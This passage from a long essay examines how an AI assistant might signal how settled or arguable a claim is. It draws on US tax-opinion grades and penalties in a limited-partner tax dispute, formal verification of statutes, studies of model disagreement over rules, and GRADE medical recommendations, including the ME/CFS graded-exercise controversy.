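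Suppose 60 of 100 readers think that an insurance policy covers a loss, 40 think that it does not, and everyone guesses that 70 of the 100 agree with them. Both groups believe they hold the common view, but the larger group overestimates agreement by 10 people and the smaller group by 30. A lawyer with an unusual reading of "limited partner" may therefore be especially bad at noticing that it is unusual.

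People's policy preferences also affect whether they judge a text to be ambiguous. In *Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010), Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani gave law students statutes to interpret and asked which outcome they preferred as policy. Some students were asked whether the text was ambiguous, and their answers depended strongly on the outcome they preferred. Others were asked whether ordinary readers would be likely to agree on its meaning, and their answers did not show the same bias.

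This suggests that advisers should ask whether other competent readers would agree with their reading, rather than whether it seems clear to them. That advice has limits, because the contract study shows that people also guess badly about other readers. But both studies used short texts, and a tax lawyer with a week to research a question can find out what other lawyers have argued instead of guessing.

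### Searching for the other side

An AI system can do some of this research for each claim in a reply by searching for authorities that support the claim, then searching separately for ones that contradict it. For each result, it should record the court, the date, the facts and whether the decision still stands. If the claim is that the Boston analyst is exempt, the system should find the Tax Court's passive-investor test on one side and the two appeals court rulings on the other. It should also find that neither appeals court has jurisdiction over Boston.

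An assistant may not notice when a search fails. Heydari and Leowald point out that retrieval makes invented citations less common but cannot guarantee that a source is controlling, current or relevant to the claim. Twenty law firm articles that summarise the January opinion amount to one authority. A search for opposing views can also make a question look disputed when experts agree on it. An assistant can easily find tax protesters' arguments that wages are not income, but American courts dismiss those arguments as frivolous. A search will also miss a good argument that nobody has published.

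To look for unpublished arguments, the assistant can ask a model for the strongest case against a claim and then check every authority it cites. The assistant can also check what the opposing argument has to contradict. An argument that guaranteed payments for services are exempt has to contradict the words of the statute, while an argument that the analyst owes tax can rely on a Tax Court decision that still applies in much of the country. Both may be equally well written, but only the argument against the analyst is a reason to call the claim arguable.

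The method can reveal disputes that a search for rulings would miss. Proskauer reports that in August 2026, Soroban's lawyers argued that its partners would pass even the Fifth Circuit's management test, because the partnership's documents forbid limited partners to manage the business. A model might have raised that argument before anyone made it, by asking whether the outcome should depend on the documents or on the partners' conduct. The Second Circuit ruled against Soroban the following month, so an argument that competent lawyers will make can still be a poor basis for a tax return. Models can also write persuasively for a hopeless position, so someone still has to judge whether a competent lawyer would make the argument in court.

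### Rewording rules and comparing models

Disagreement among models may also be a clue that a claim is arguable. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) studied such disagreement using 56 rules adapted from a constitution that Anthropic had written for its Claude models. One rule required responses to be cautious, and another required them to support equality. The researchers asked five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families whether chatbot responses from real conversations with people complied with each rule.

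For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in more than 85 percent of conversations. One of those two required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". Many conversations with a chatbot have no obvious connection to humanity's benefit, so the judgment depends on whether silence on the subject counts as breaking the rule.

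He and colleagues measured the amount of disagreement with Shannon entropy. If p(y) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict y, the entropy is

D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

With five models and two possible verdicts, D is 0 when all five agree, about 0.72 when one dissents and about 0.97 when they split three to two. A single dissenter therefore counts as substantial disagreement. This is useful when searching for possible disputes, but it also means that one weak model can cause a settled claim to be flagged as disputed.

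In another experiment, the researchers gave a single model 12 interpretive strategies based on principles that lawyers use, such as reading a text narrowly or reading it in light of its purpose. They chose the five rules that produced the most disagreement among the strategies and had a second model rewrite them, which almost eliminated the disagreement. When "minimize overall threats to humanity" was rewritten as an instruction to prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm, the average entropy, a measure of disagreement, fell from 0.413 to 0.033.

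An assistant can look for disputes over interpretation by rewording a rule. It writes several versions that should mean the same thing, applies each to the same facts and checks whether the verdict changes. If it does, the answer may depend on a choice of words that experts would dispute. The assistant should first answer the original question several times, because models sometimes change their answers even when the wording stays the same.

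It is hard to write versions that mean the same thing. One original rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the revised rule only forbade it to promote or condone torture. A soup recipe clearly satisfies the revised rule but arguably breaks the original. Most of the seven people who reviewed the revisions saw no substantial change of meaning in the versions the researchers selected, but He and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can change what a rule requires. In the tax case, replacing "limited partner" with "partner who has limited liability" would make every model agree that the manager is exempt, but only because the new wording adopts the liability reading.

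A panel of models is most likely to fail when all its members share a tendency. He and colleagues took cases where a narrow and a broad reading led to opposite verdicts, and checked which verdict each of five models gave without instructions. All five leaned towards the broad reading overall, although the tendency varied from rule to rule. The models could therefore all agree in a case where a careful reader would reach the opposite verdict. Models that learned from the same outdated articles could likewise agree on the withdrawn January rule.

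Telling the models to use different strategies, such as following a rule's text or its purpose, can expose some of these hidden disputes. It would not reliably expose the one in *K Alain*, because the majority and the dissent both claimed to follow the statute's text. Giving every model the same strategy tends to reduce disagreement among them, as the researchers found with the five rules that had divided the panel most, but experts outside the panel would disagree as much as before.

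The study also did not test whether the models disagreed among themselves about the same cases that divide human experts. A divided panel is a good reason to investigate a claim further, but a unanimous one is weak evidence that the claim is settled.

### Verifying only what is fixed

Some claims leave so little room for interpretation that a computer can check them exactly. Heydari and Leowald call these bound determinations, and give deadlines, tax computations and eligibility rules as examples. They propose having a language model translate the law into a formal language and a separate program, with no language model in it, check the result. Another model then explains the verified steps in ordinary prose. Errors in the explanation may mislead a reader, but they cannot alter the verified result.

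German deadlines show how this would work. If an event on January 31 starts a one-month period, the period ends on the last day of February, because there is no February 31. If that day is a Saturday, a Sunday or a public holiday, the deadline moves to the next working day. The checker can prove that the program follows these rules for every possible date and never sets a deadline before the event that triggers it.

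The formal language extends Catala, a programming language designed for statutes, which often state a general rule and then list exceptions. If exactly one exception applies, the program returns that exception's result. If none applies and the general rule's condition is met, it returns the general result. If two exceptions apply, it returns a conflict error, and if no rule covers the case, it returns an empty result. Coding statutes this way exposed a fault in the software that France used to calculate family benefits.

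A conflict error shows that coded rules clash, but it does not reveal a dispute about what a word means, because the programmer or model had to choose one meaning to write the code. A program that defined "limited partner" by limited liability would return zero tax for every manager with limited liability, and the checker would confirm that the result followed from the code. Heydari and Leowald call the distance between the law and its coded version the specification gap. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala and 88.8 percent of the code had valid syntax, but such code can still contain the wrong rule. They have not yet tested their full design against other legal AI systems.

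One way to reduce this problem is to code both readings and look for cases where they give different results. Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025) did this in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* for section 121 of the tax code, which exempts some of the profit from selling a home. In their example, a husband has owned and lived in a house since 1996. His wife moves in when they marry in January 1999, and they sell a year later because her place of work has changed. She has lived there for half of the two years normally required. The statute bases their exemption limit on either a joint cap or the sum of two individual limits, "whichever is applicable", but doesn't specify which applies. The joint cap gives $500,000, while the individual limits give $375,000, made up of $250,000 for the husband and half that for the wife.

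GPT-4o, a model from 2024, identified the inconsistency under only one of three prompting strategies, and adding coded rules to the prompts did not improve that score. Once the researchers had coded both readings, an ordinary logic program found the conflict every time, but they already knew about it from the work of Sarah Lawsky, a tax scholar. The experiment shows that a program can reliably find where known readings conflict, which is easier than discovering a new dispute. The program also covers only the statute. A Treasury regulation now tells couples to add their individual limits, so an adviser who reported the $500,000 reading as equally available would be wrong about current practice.

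For arguable claims, Heydari and Leowald propose a weaker check. A program could confirm that an argument about the manager addresses hiring, committee votes and investment decisions, and that its conclusion follows from its findings on each. The language model, not the program, would have to judge whether those findings amount to a "significant" role, and the reply would have to identify this as a judgement.

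One objection is that exact verification would then apply only to trivial questions. Heydari and Leowald reply that courts keep turning arguable questions into settled ones. If a court has banned mopeds from a park because their speed endangers pedestrians, a later court must treat an equally fast scooter the same way, but can still decide either way about an ambulance. This is a good reason to expect more claims to become checkable as decisions accumulate. But the dredge case and the two Fifth Circuit opinions show that courts also reopen questions. A program verified against the January rule would still have calculated a tax of zero in September.

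## Grades of confidence in tax and legal opinions

Tax lawyers often advise on claims that no program can verify, and they have a standard vocabulary for stating their confidence. A tax position is the treatment that a taxpayer claims on a return, such as leaving the Boston analyst's profit share out of self-employment income. American practitioners grade how likely a position is to be upheld, on a scale from "frivolous" to "will". The grade can determine whether a taxpayer who loses in court pays a penalty as well as the tax, and whether disclosing the position to the IRS would prevent that penalty.

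### The grades and their numbers

Reasonable basis is the lowest grade that gives a taxpayer any protection. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Negligence or disregard of rules or regulations* (2011), it is a much higher standard than "not frivolous", and a "merely arguable" position does not meet it. A position generally qualifies if it is reasonably based on at least one recognised authority.

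Substantial authority is a higher grade. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial understatement of income tax*, a position has it when the authorities supporting the position have substantial weight in relation to those against it. The supporting authorities need not outweigh the opposing ones, so two opposite positions can both have substantial authority. "More likely than not" is higher again, and means the position has a greater than 50 percent chance of surviving a challenge.

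The grades "should" and "will" come from professional custom. Rothman (2011), in *Tax Opinion Practice*, reserves "will" for cases with no material risk of being wrong. A "should" opinion expresses much more confidence than "more likely than not" but leaves a risk that a client cannot ignore. Rothman considers "should" one of the least well-defined grades.

The tax regulations once defined another grade, "realistic possibility of success", as roughly a one-in-three chance. The Treasury has withdrawn that definition, but the professional standards for accountants still use the phrase, according to The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions*.

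| Grade | Definition in the penalty regulations | Number in law | Customary figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will | None | None | Near certainty |
| Should | None | None | Well above 50 percent |
| More likely than not | Yes | Over 50 percent | Over 50 percent |
| Substantial authority | Yes | None | About 40 percent |
| Realistic possibility of success | Withdrawn | Formerly about one in three | About one in three |
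| Reasonable basis | Yes | None | 10 to 20 percent |
| Frivolous | None, only a contrast with reasonable basis | None | Lower than reasonable basis |

The percentages customarily attached to these standards vary. The Federal Bar Association's *Reliance on Authorities Penalties and Penalty Defenses* (2022) puts substantial authority at 40 percent or more. *Ethical Problems for Tax Lawyers* gives about 40 percent for substantial authority and 10 to 20 percent for reasonable basis. Doran (2013) says that a taxpayer in an ordinary transaction may rely on a one-in-five chance. A client who hears only "reasonable basis" cannot tell whether the adviser means 10 or 20 percent.

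An AI assistant that calls a tax position "arguable" can be misunderstood. The analyst's exemption is arguable in the sense that competent experts dispute it, but a tax professional may take "merely arguable" to mean that the position is too weak to protect anyone. The professional meaning has also changed. An older rule in the Code of Federal Regulations treated a position that was "arguable but fairly unlikely to prevail" as having a reasonable basis. According to a Treasury notice reprinted by Tax Notes, Congress raised the minimum for protection through disclosure from "not frivolous" to reasonable basis in 1993. The current definition dates from the IRS's *Definition of Reasonable Basis* (1998).

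### How to weigh authorities

The regulation on substantial authority lists the sources that count, including statutes, Treasury regulations (even proposed ones), court cases, IRS rulings and congressional committee reports. Treatises, journal articles and lawyers' opinions do not count, although the authorities they discuss do.

An authority's weight depends on its relevance, its reasoning and the type of document. A case with materially different facts has little relevance, and a ruling that only states a conclusion is usually less persuasive than one that applies the law to the facts. A private letter ruling, which the IRS issues to a single taxpayer, generally carries very little weight after ten years. A taxpayer can have substantial authority for a position supported only by a well-reasoned reading of the statute.

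The taxpayer's location matters less for the penalty than for the tax. Decisions from any region count towards substantial authority, so the Boston analyst can cite the Fifth Circuit's August opinion even though it does not bind courts in Massachusetts. The Tax Court's passive-investor decision weighs on the other side. Controlling precedent from the taxpayer's own appeals court is enough to establish substantial authority, whatever other courts have decided.

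Moore (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Modifies the Definition of Limited Partner for Self-Employment Tax*, considers the August opinion substantial authority for partners who have limited liability and do not manage the business. Moore wrote before the Second Circuit ruled against Soroban's principals. But that ruling probably helps an analyst who manages nothing, because the judges accepted that an exempt partner may provide some services.

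A taxpayer is protected if substantial authority existed either when the taxpayer filed the return or on the last day of the tax year. Suppose two partners in Houston help run their firms and leave their profit shares out of self-employment income for 2025. One files in April 2026, when the January opinion is still controlling precedent in Texas, and so has substantial authority. The other files in October, after the judges have withdrawn that opinion. The year-end rule does not help, because the opinion did not exist on December 31, 2025. Both may owe the same tax, but the October filer needs other authority to avoid a penalty. An assistant that considers only current law would miss the April filer's protection.

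Judges can disagree about how well supported a tax position is, as well as about the tax itself. The trial court in *NPR Investments, L.L.C. v. USA* held that the understatement penalty did not apply. The Fifth Circuit held in 2014 that it did, because it found no substantial authority for the way the taxpayers had treated their transactions.

A high grade from an adviser does not guarantee protection from penalties either. Long-Term Capital Holdings, a business connected with the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, had advice that a court "should" approve its tax treatment. The trial court rejected its defence of reasonable cause and good faith, according to the appeal brief reprinted by Tax Notes. *Taxpayer Civil Penalty Protection* (2008) reports that the company appealed only against the penalties and lost in 2005.

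### Why the chance of escaping audit does not count

Suppose a position has a 15 percent chance of success in court, and the IRS examines one return in a hundred. The taxpayer would keep the money more than 99 percent of the time, almost always because nobody checked. If advisers could factor the odds of an audit into their opinions, they could describe nearly any position as safe.

Under the regulation, therefore, anyone assessing whether a position has substantial authority or a reasonable basis may not count the chance that the IRS will not audit the return or will overlook the item in an audit. Circular 230, the Treasury's rules for professionals who represent taxpayers before the IRS, has a similar ban for written advice, which FindLaw reproduces. Rothman traces part of the concern to a 1985 ethics opinion in which the American Bar Association warned that some lawyers were using weak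 claims to exploit the audit "lottery".

The odds of an audit don't affect what the law requires, though Holmes's bad man would want to know them. If the fund manager asks whether the IRS is likely to notice, an assistant should not let the answer affect its assessment of the exemption. It should also avoid phrases such as "low risk", which could mean either that the legal argument is strong or that an audit is unlikely.

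### The fund manager at two assumed grades

Suppose the fund manager lives in Boston, leaves the profit share out of self-employment income and later loses in court. The correct tax for the year was $300,000, but the return showed $260,000. These figures are invented, and the two grades in the table are assumptions, not assessments of the manager's case.

The missing $40,000 is a substantial understatement because it exceeds both $5,000 and $30,000, which is 10 percent of the correct tax. The penalty is 20 percent of the missing tax, or $8,000, unless the grade or a disclosure on Form 8275 protects the manager.

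| Assumed grade | Manager does not disclose | Manager discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial authority | $40,000 in tax, no penalty | $40,000 in tax, no penalty |
| Reasonable basis only | $40,000 in tax and an $8,000 penalty | $40,000 in tax, no penalty |

The manager would owe interest in every case. If the position has substantial authority, Moore sees no reason to disclose reliance on the August opinion. If it has only a reasonable basis, the manager must disclose to be protected from the penalty, but can choose to risk the penalty instead. Without a reasonable basis, disclosure gives no protection. At any grade, a manager who had reasonable cause and acted in good faith may still escape the penalty.

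The person who prepares the return faces a separate penalty of $1,000 or half the income from the work, whichever is greater. A preparer who earned $6,000 from this return would risk $3,000 if the position had only a reasonable basis and nobody disclosed it.

The consequences depend on more than the grade. If the correct tax had been $500,000, the same missing $40,000 would have been less than 10 percent of it, and this penalty would not have applied at either grade. The manager also has to check Schedule K-1, the form on which a partnership reports each partner's share of income. If the partnership counted the profit share as self-employment income and the manager's return does not, Moore recommends filing Form 8082 to report the inconsistency. Under the negligence regulation, an unexplained inconsistency of this kind strongly indicates negligence.

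Moore also warns that a court might find a taxpayer negligent for ignoring the IRS's form instructions, and that disclosing the position would not prevent the penalty. The risk seems small if Moore is right about substantial authority, because a position with even a reasonable basis is not negligent under the regulation.

### Turning an argument into a percentage

A conclusion that depends on several uncertain steps can be much weaker than any of them. Federal Tax Procedure (2019) gives the example of two legal issues, each with a 51 percent chance of going the taxpayer's way, where the second matters only if the taxpayer wins the first. The chance of winning both is about 26 percent. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the First Circuit will adopt the management reading and, if it does, a 70 percent chance that the manager will pass the test. The manager's chance of winning by that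 route is 49 percent, which falls short of "more likely than not" even though each step is fairly likely.

Rothman describes a different difficulty, in which a transaction has three possible legal characterisations with chances of 30, 30 and 40 percent. The adviser may be sure which is most likely but unable to say that any is more likely than not. Some practitioners would add to one outcome's chance the chances of others that are as good or better for the client. Rothman opposes this for legal opinions, partly because an outcome that is better in one year or for one partner may be worse in another year or for another partner.

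This difficulty may not arise when several readings lead to the same tax result. Suppose an adviser gives the liability reading a 10 percent chance in the analyst's case, the management reading 45 percent and the passive-investor reading 45 percent. No reading passes 50 percent, but the analyst is exempt under the liability reading and probably exempt under the management reading. If the management reading certainly exempted the analyst, the total chance of exemption would be 55 percent. An assistant should therefore grade its confidence in the answer to the user's question as well as in each reading.

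Some arguments may be too close to grade. Rothman leans towards the view that an adviser may sometimes have to say "I just don't know". One school of practitioners disagrees, holding that either a position or its opposite must be more likely than not, so an adviser can always give an opinion one way or the other. Rothman's view seems right, because even if one side must be stronger, the adviser may not be able to tell which. A language model can always produce a number, so its developers would have to train it to decline in such cases.

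### Company accounts and reasoned letters

Companies that follow American accounting rules must also grade uncertain income tax positions for their investors. The rule, originally called FIN 48 and now part of the standard ASC 740-10, has two steps. A company can record a benefit from a position only if the position is more likely than not to succeed on its merits, assuming the tax authority examines it and knows all the facts. The company then records the largest amount it has more than a 50 percent chance of keeping in a settlement.

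Suppose a position that passes the first step could save $100,000. The company sees a 30 percent chance of keeping the full amount, a 15 percent chance of keeping $70,000, a 25 percent chance of keeping $50,000 and a 30 percent chance of keeping nothing. It records $50,000, because it has a 70 percent chance of keeping at least that much but only a 45 percent chance of keeping at least $70,000.

The accounting test and the penalty test can give different results for the same position. A company whose position has a 45 percent chance of success might have substantial authority and could claim the full benefit on its tax return without risking the understatement penalty, but it would have to record no benefit in its accounts. Both results are correct because the penalty rules are about whether a taxpayer deserves punishment for losing, while investors use the accounts to see how much of the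 money the company can expect to keep.

In loan and securities transactions, lawyers also write formal opinion letters. A letter on a routine point may state only a conclusion. When the law is uncertain, lawyers often write a reasoned opinion, which sets out the authorities, the contrary arguments and the steps to the conclusion. For example, a lender may ask for one on whether a bankruptcy judge could use a subsidiary's assets to pay its parent company's debts. The wording of such a letter has no fixed meaning tied to a penalty scale, so the letter's value depends more on its analysis.

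Rothman notes that "will" tax opinions often omit the reasoning because the answer is straightforward. For the accounting test, auditors are likely to give more weight to a reasoned opinion. An AI assistant could sensibly follow this practice by giving a short answer on guaranteed payments and explaining fully why the analyst's exemption is in doubt.

### What people take the phrases to mean

Wood LLP's *The Uneasy Topic of Tax Opinion* observes that practitioners and clients define the opinion standards differently. This is a practitioner's observation, not a measurement, and there seems to be little evidence about these exact phrases. A well-known case from intelligence work shows how widely readings of an undefined phrase can vary. In 1951, American analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who led their work, had meant about a 65 percent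 chance. He later found that the colleagues who had agreed on the wording had meant anything from 20 to 80 percent.

The numbers Kent's colleagues gave show that people can agree on a phrase without noticing that they disagree about the odds. This is a particular risk for the grades that have no number in law. Because his colleagues were not tax clients, their numbers are only weak evidence of how clients read "should".

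The tax terms are also easy to misread. A position can have "substantial authority" and still be more likely to fail than succeed, although the term sounds like strong official support. "Reasonable basis" may by custom mean a one-in-ten chance, but it sounds like a sound reason to file. "Should" ranks above "more likely than not", but Rothman points out that it looks like a judgement about what the law ought to be. In everyday speech it can also sound like a mild hope, as in "the train should be here soon".

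### Could an AI system use the ladder?

The best argument for teaching AI systems the ladder is that users need to know the consequences of each grade. Under Circular 230, a professional who advises on a return position must tell the client about any penalty that is reasonably likely and how disclosure could prevent it. An assistant that explains only the three readings of "limited partner" would leave the analyst without this information.

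The label should come after a plain explanation of what it means. An assistant could tell the analyst:

> Two recent appeals court decisions support leaving your profit share out, but you would owe tax on it under the Tax Court's test. A tax professional might conclude that you have "substantial authority". That would normally protect you from the 20 percent understatement penalty if you lost, but it would not mean you are likely to win.

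The assistant has to weigh the authorities before it can use even this cautious wording. It could reliably collect decisions, record their dates and remove sources that do not count. The Tax Adviser's *A substantial-authority scorecard and example for excluding Sec. 1202 gain* (2019) offers a scorecard for comparing the authorities. But somebody still has to judge how persuasive each decision is and how closely its facts match the client's, and a total score could hide a poor judgement on either point.

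An assistant's opinion does not count as authority, but substantial authority is an objective test, so a relevant case counts whether a lawyer or a chatbot found it. By contrast, the defence of good-faith reliance on advice depends partly on whether trusting the adviser was reasonable, so a saved conversation with a chatbot may not satisfy a court.

Doran objects to the standards themselves, arguing that taxpayers should report only positions they reasonably and in good faith believe to be correct. A one-in-five chance falls well short of that. An assistant that teaches millions of people the minimum grade could encourage them to claim tax benefits they do not believe they are entitled to. The objection is serious, but it does not justify hiding the penalty rules from someone with a close question. The assistant can first say which answer it thinks is correct, then explain what would happen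 if the manager filed on a different one.

A standard warning on every reply would not help readers tell settled answers from disputed ones, because it would appear on both. Under earlier Treasury rules, many tax lawyers added a disclaimer to all their written messages saying that nobody could rely on the advice to avoid penalties. The IRS dropped those rules in 2014 and said it expected the routine disclaimers to stop, as Schreiber reported.

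### Predicted odds of winning

Some software predicts how a court would rule instead of assigning a grade of confidence. Blue J, a Canadian company whose founders include the law professors Benjamin Alarie, Anthony Niblett and Albert Yoon, developed a program that compares a client's facts with those of past tax cases and estimates the probability of each outcome. The three professors described the approach in a 2016 article, using disputes over whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor. These disputes suit the method because courts have decided many of them by looking at similar facts, such as who owns the tools and who controls the hours.

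Independent research suggests that court outcomes can be forecast, but it gives less support for using those forecasts as grades of legal confidence. In a 2004 study, Theodore Ruger and colleagues compared a statistical model with legal experts on cases from the US Supreme Court's 2002 term. The model correctly predicted 75 percent of the outcomes and the experts 59 percent. The model used only six general features of each case, such as which appeals court it came from and what kind of party had brought it, so it could predict results well without weighing any legal authority.

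A prediction of 60 percent from such a model would not establish that a position is "more likely than not" correct for tax purposes. Under the regulation on tax shelters, for example, a taxpayer who relies on that grade must have analysed the facts and authorities, or have reasonably relied on a professional who did. The prediction could still help the taxpayer decide whether to settle.

The outcome of the limited-partner dispute is also hard to predict from past decisions. Courts have decided few cases on the exception, and the Fifth Circuit introduced its "significant role" test only in August 2026. Earlier Tax Court decisions show which partners were too active under the passive-investor test, but not how much management the new test allows. The decided cases are also unusual, because many disputes settle and courts decide only the rest. A tool could give the Boston analyst a precise percentage,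 but the analyst would need to know how many similar cases it was based on and whether courts had decided them under the same test.

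## Conditional and conflicting recommendations in medicine

Many organisations that write medical guidelines use the GRADE system (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to give a treatment two grades, one for how certain the evidence is and one for how strongly they recommend the treatment. An assistant that confuses the two may tell patients that experts disagree about a treatment when the experts agree and have left the choice to the patient.

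### Certainty and strength

Certainty is how much confidence the evidence deserves. Evidence from randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, normally starts at high certainty, and observational evidence usually starts at low. *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations on the Appropriateness of Prescriptions and Diagnostic Tests* lists five reasons for lowering the rating: biased studies, inconsistent results, imprecise results, unpublished results, and studies of different patients or treatments from those in the guideline (indirectness). A very large effect can raise the rating of observational evidence. The final rating is high, moderate, low or very low.

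According to the *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment*, a recommendation is strong if all or almost all informed people would follow it, and conditional if most would but a substantial number would not. A doctor giving a conditional recommendation should therefore take time to find out what the patient wants.

Suppose large, careful trials show that a drug cuts the yearly risk of a stroke from 2 percent to 1 percent but makes one patient in five constantly tired. The evidence is highly certain, but the recommendation should still be conditional because some people would accept the tiredness and others would not.

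A recommendation can also be strong when the evidence is of low certainty. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) reserves strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty except in special circumstances. In one such circumstance, a guideline panel might strongly recommend a cheap, low-risk antidote to a deadly poison even though nobody has tested the antidote in a trial.

A conditional recommendation does not by itself make a question contested, because experts may agree about a drug's effects and agree that patients should decide. When they do, an assistant should describe the trade-off and ask the patient which outcome matters more. Guyatt wants guideline panels to state the values behind their recommendations, which would let an assistant tell patients whose priorities the advice is based on.

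### Whether readers understand the wording

Guideline writers often use verbs to show how strong a recommendation is. In the *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering*, "clinicians should" marks a strong recommendation and "clinicians can consider" a conditional one. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) makes a similar distinction when it tells clinicians to "offer" a treatment or to "consider" it. Patients who read these guidelines may not notice that the verbs have special meanings.

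Wording may not reliably convey how strong a recommendation is. In *How "Should" We Write Guideline Recommendations?* (2010), Edwin Lomotan and colleagues asked people in health services how much obligation various terms convey. "Must" conveyed the most and "may" the least, so readers notice broad differences. But in a 2012 randomised trial with doctors, Elie Akl and colleagues compared several wordings and found none clearly best at conveying strength. In an earlier trial with members of the public, Akl's group found that symbols conveyed strength better than numbers. These studies tested how people interpret recommendations, which is easier to measure than whether they make better decisions about their own treatment.

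Organisations also define labels such as "strong" and "weak" differently. The *Evidence-Based Consensus on the Diagnosis and Treatment of Advanced HER2-Positive and HER2-Low* breast cancer, from Colombia, requires at least 95 percent of experts to vote in favour on key points before a recommendation counts as strong. In the *International Guideline on the Diagnosis, Treatment, and Monitoring of Long‐Chain Fatty Acid* disorders, "weak" can mean that the evidence is poor or that good studies found little difference between treatments. A patient needs to know which, because better research might change the advice in the first case but probably not in the second. An assistant should look up the organisation's definition before explaining a label.

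### Why guidelines conflict

Guidelines from different organisations often conflict. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026) cites a review of advice on preventing cardiovascular disease in which only 44 of 124 groups of recommendations were consistent.

Two panels may reach different conclusions because they used different evidence. One may have finished before an important trial, or excluded studies that the other accepted. Panels can also appraise the same trial differently, for example if only one trusts patients' reports of their symptoms. Even panels that agree about a treatment's effects may value them differently, as when one cares more about avoiding a rare but serious harm.

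The assistant's explanation should depend on why the recommendations differ. If the panels used different evidence, the assistant should give the dates and say which studies each panel used. If they appraised a trial differently, the question is contested, and the assistant should explain what the experts dispute about the trial. If they applied different values, the patient's own preferences may settle the matter.

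### Graded exercise for ME/CFS

All three causes are present in a long dispute over myalgic encephalomyelitis, also called chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS). The illness is chronic, and its cause is unknown. Its core symptom is post-exertional malaise, in which even mild activity can make a patient worse for days or weeks.

In 2007 NICE recommended graded exercise therapy, which increases a patient's activity in steps, and cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking therapy. In 2021 it told clinicians not to offer graded exercise and limited CBT to helping people manage their symptoms and distress. *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence*, a paper critical of the change, calls it a U-turn.

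The 2021 text restricts exercise but does not ban it. As reproduced in the ME Association's *Incorporating physical activity and exercise*, it rules out exercise as a cure and any programme with "fixed incremental increases in physical activity or exercise". It allows a programme in which patients first reduce their activity, keep it steady for a time, then raise or lower it within their energy limits.

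NICE defines graded exercise therapy by its fixed increases in exercise and by the theory that physical deconditioning and avoidance of exercise keep patients ill. The Independent quoted Alastair Miller, a consultant physician, as objecting that most clinics had always tailored the increases to the patient. So the two sides partly disagree about what the term means, as judges did over "limited partner". A clinic might call its flexible programme "graded exercise" and still follow much of NICE's advice.

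Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) assessed both therapies for the health ministry. The table draws on IQWiG's *Myalgic encephalomyelitis / Chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS)* (2023), which compares its findings with those of other organisations.

| Organisation and year | Type of document | Graded exercise | CBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, 2007 | Guideline | Recommended it | Recommended it |
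| US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, 2016 | Evidence review | Found no evidence of benefit after excluding trials with an older definition of the illness | Found less fatigue, on weak evidence |
| NICE, 2021 | Guideline | Advised against offering it | Said it may help people manage symptoms and distress |
| German fatigue guideline, 2022 | Guideline | Advised against exercise based on the deconditioning theory | Said clinicians can offer it, especially for accompanying symptoms |
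| IQWiG, 2023 | Evidence review | Could not reliably weigh benefits against harms | Found a weak "hint" of benefit in the short and medium term |

The reviewers used different evidence partly because older trials defined the illness differently. Some did not require patients to have post-exertional malaise, so they may have included people with other conditions. IQWiG kept only eight of 85 trials that NICE had reviewed, mostly because the others did not show that at least 80 percent of their patients had this symptom. The American agency had found evidence that graded exercise improved three outcomes, but no longer did once it excluded three trials that used the older definition.

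Appraisal matters most for PACE, a large British trial published in 2011 that compared graded exercise, CBT, pacing (a form of activity management), and specialist medical care alone. Patients knew which treatment they were getting and reported their own fatigue, so their expectations could have influenced the results. IQWiG rated the trial at high risk of bias but still used it as evidence, and gave its own conclusion about CBT its lowest grade of certainty. NICE's reviewers found that graded exercise improved four outcomes in adults, but NICE decided against it. Critics quoted by IQWiG say that NICE set aside trial results in favour of patients' accounts. A supporter quoted in The Independent says that NICE rightly discarded evidence of low and very low quality.

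IQWiG also changed its assessment of graded exercise. Its preliminary report in autumn 2022 found a hint of benefit. *ME/CFS* (2023) explains that IQWiG dropped this finding from the final report because the trials could not rule out serious harm. The average benefits were small. For example, many patients walked only a few metres further in a six-minute test after the therapy.

Patient surveys suggest more harm from graded exercise than the trials do. In surveys with more than 4,000 respondents, an average of 51 percent said they got worse after graded exercise and about 32 percent said they improved. However, people who had a bad experience may be more likely to respond, and IQWiG considers surveys unsuitable for measuring the risk. The trials do not provide a better estimate, because it is unclear how well they recorded relapses caused by the treatment.

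NICE and IQWiG therefore disagree less about graded exercise than the table might suggest. A doctor could both accept that nobody can yet weigh its benefits against its harms and conclude that clinicians should not offer it. They disagree more clearly about CBT. IQWiG found a hint that it reduces fatigue and helps people return to school or work, whereas NICE recommends it only for support. IQWiG's findings are also not treatment recommendations. In Germany, only the scientific societies that write guidelines may issue those, but IQWiG reports that readers of its preliminary report often mistook its findings for such advice.

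The dispute over values is about how much risk a small benefit can justify, and who should decide. The German guideline firmly advises against exercise based on the deconditioning theory, although some of the medical societies that helped write it published a dissent. IQWiG doubts that such an absolute rule fits German law, which requires doctors to tell patients about comparable alternatives, and would leave the decision to informed individuals. NICE's approach protects patients who might feel pressured to accept the therapy, but removes the option for those who would choose it.

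### Answers that follow a single guideline

An assistant that reads only one guideline cannot explain such a dispute. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, found this problem in an answer from OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers doctors' questions from medical literature. The answer, about a real patient at the Mayo Clinic, followed 2018 guidelines that relied on a widely available substitute measure. It ignored the patient's more precise laboratory results, left out newer guidelines, and did not indicate that other sources might interpret the results differently.

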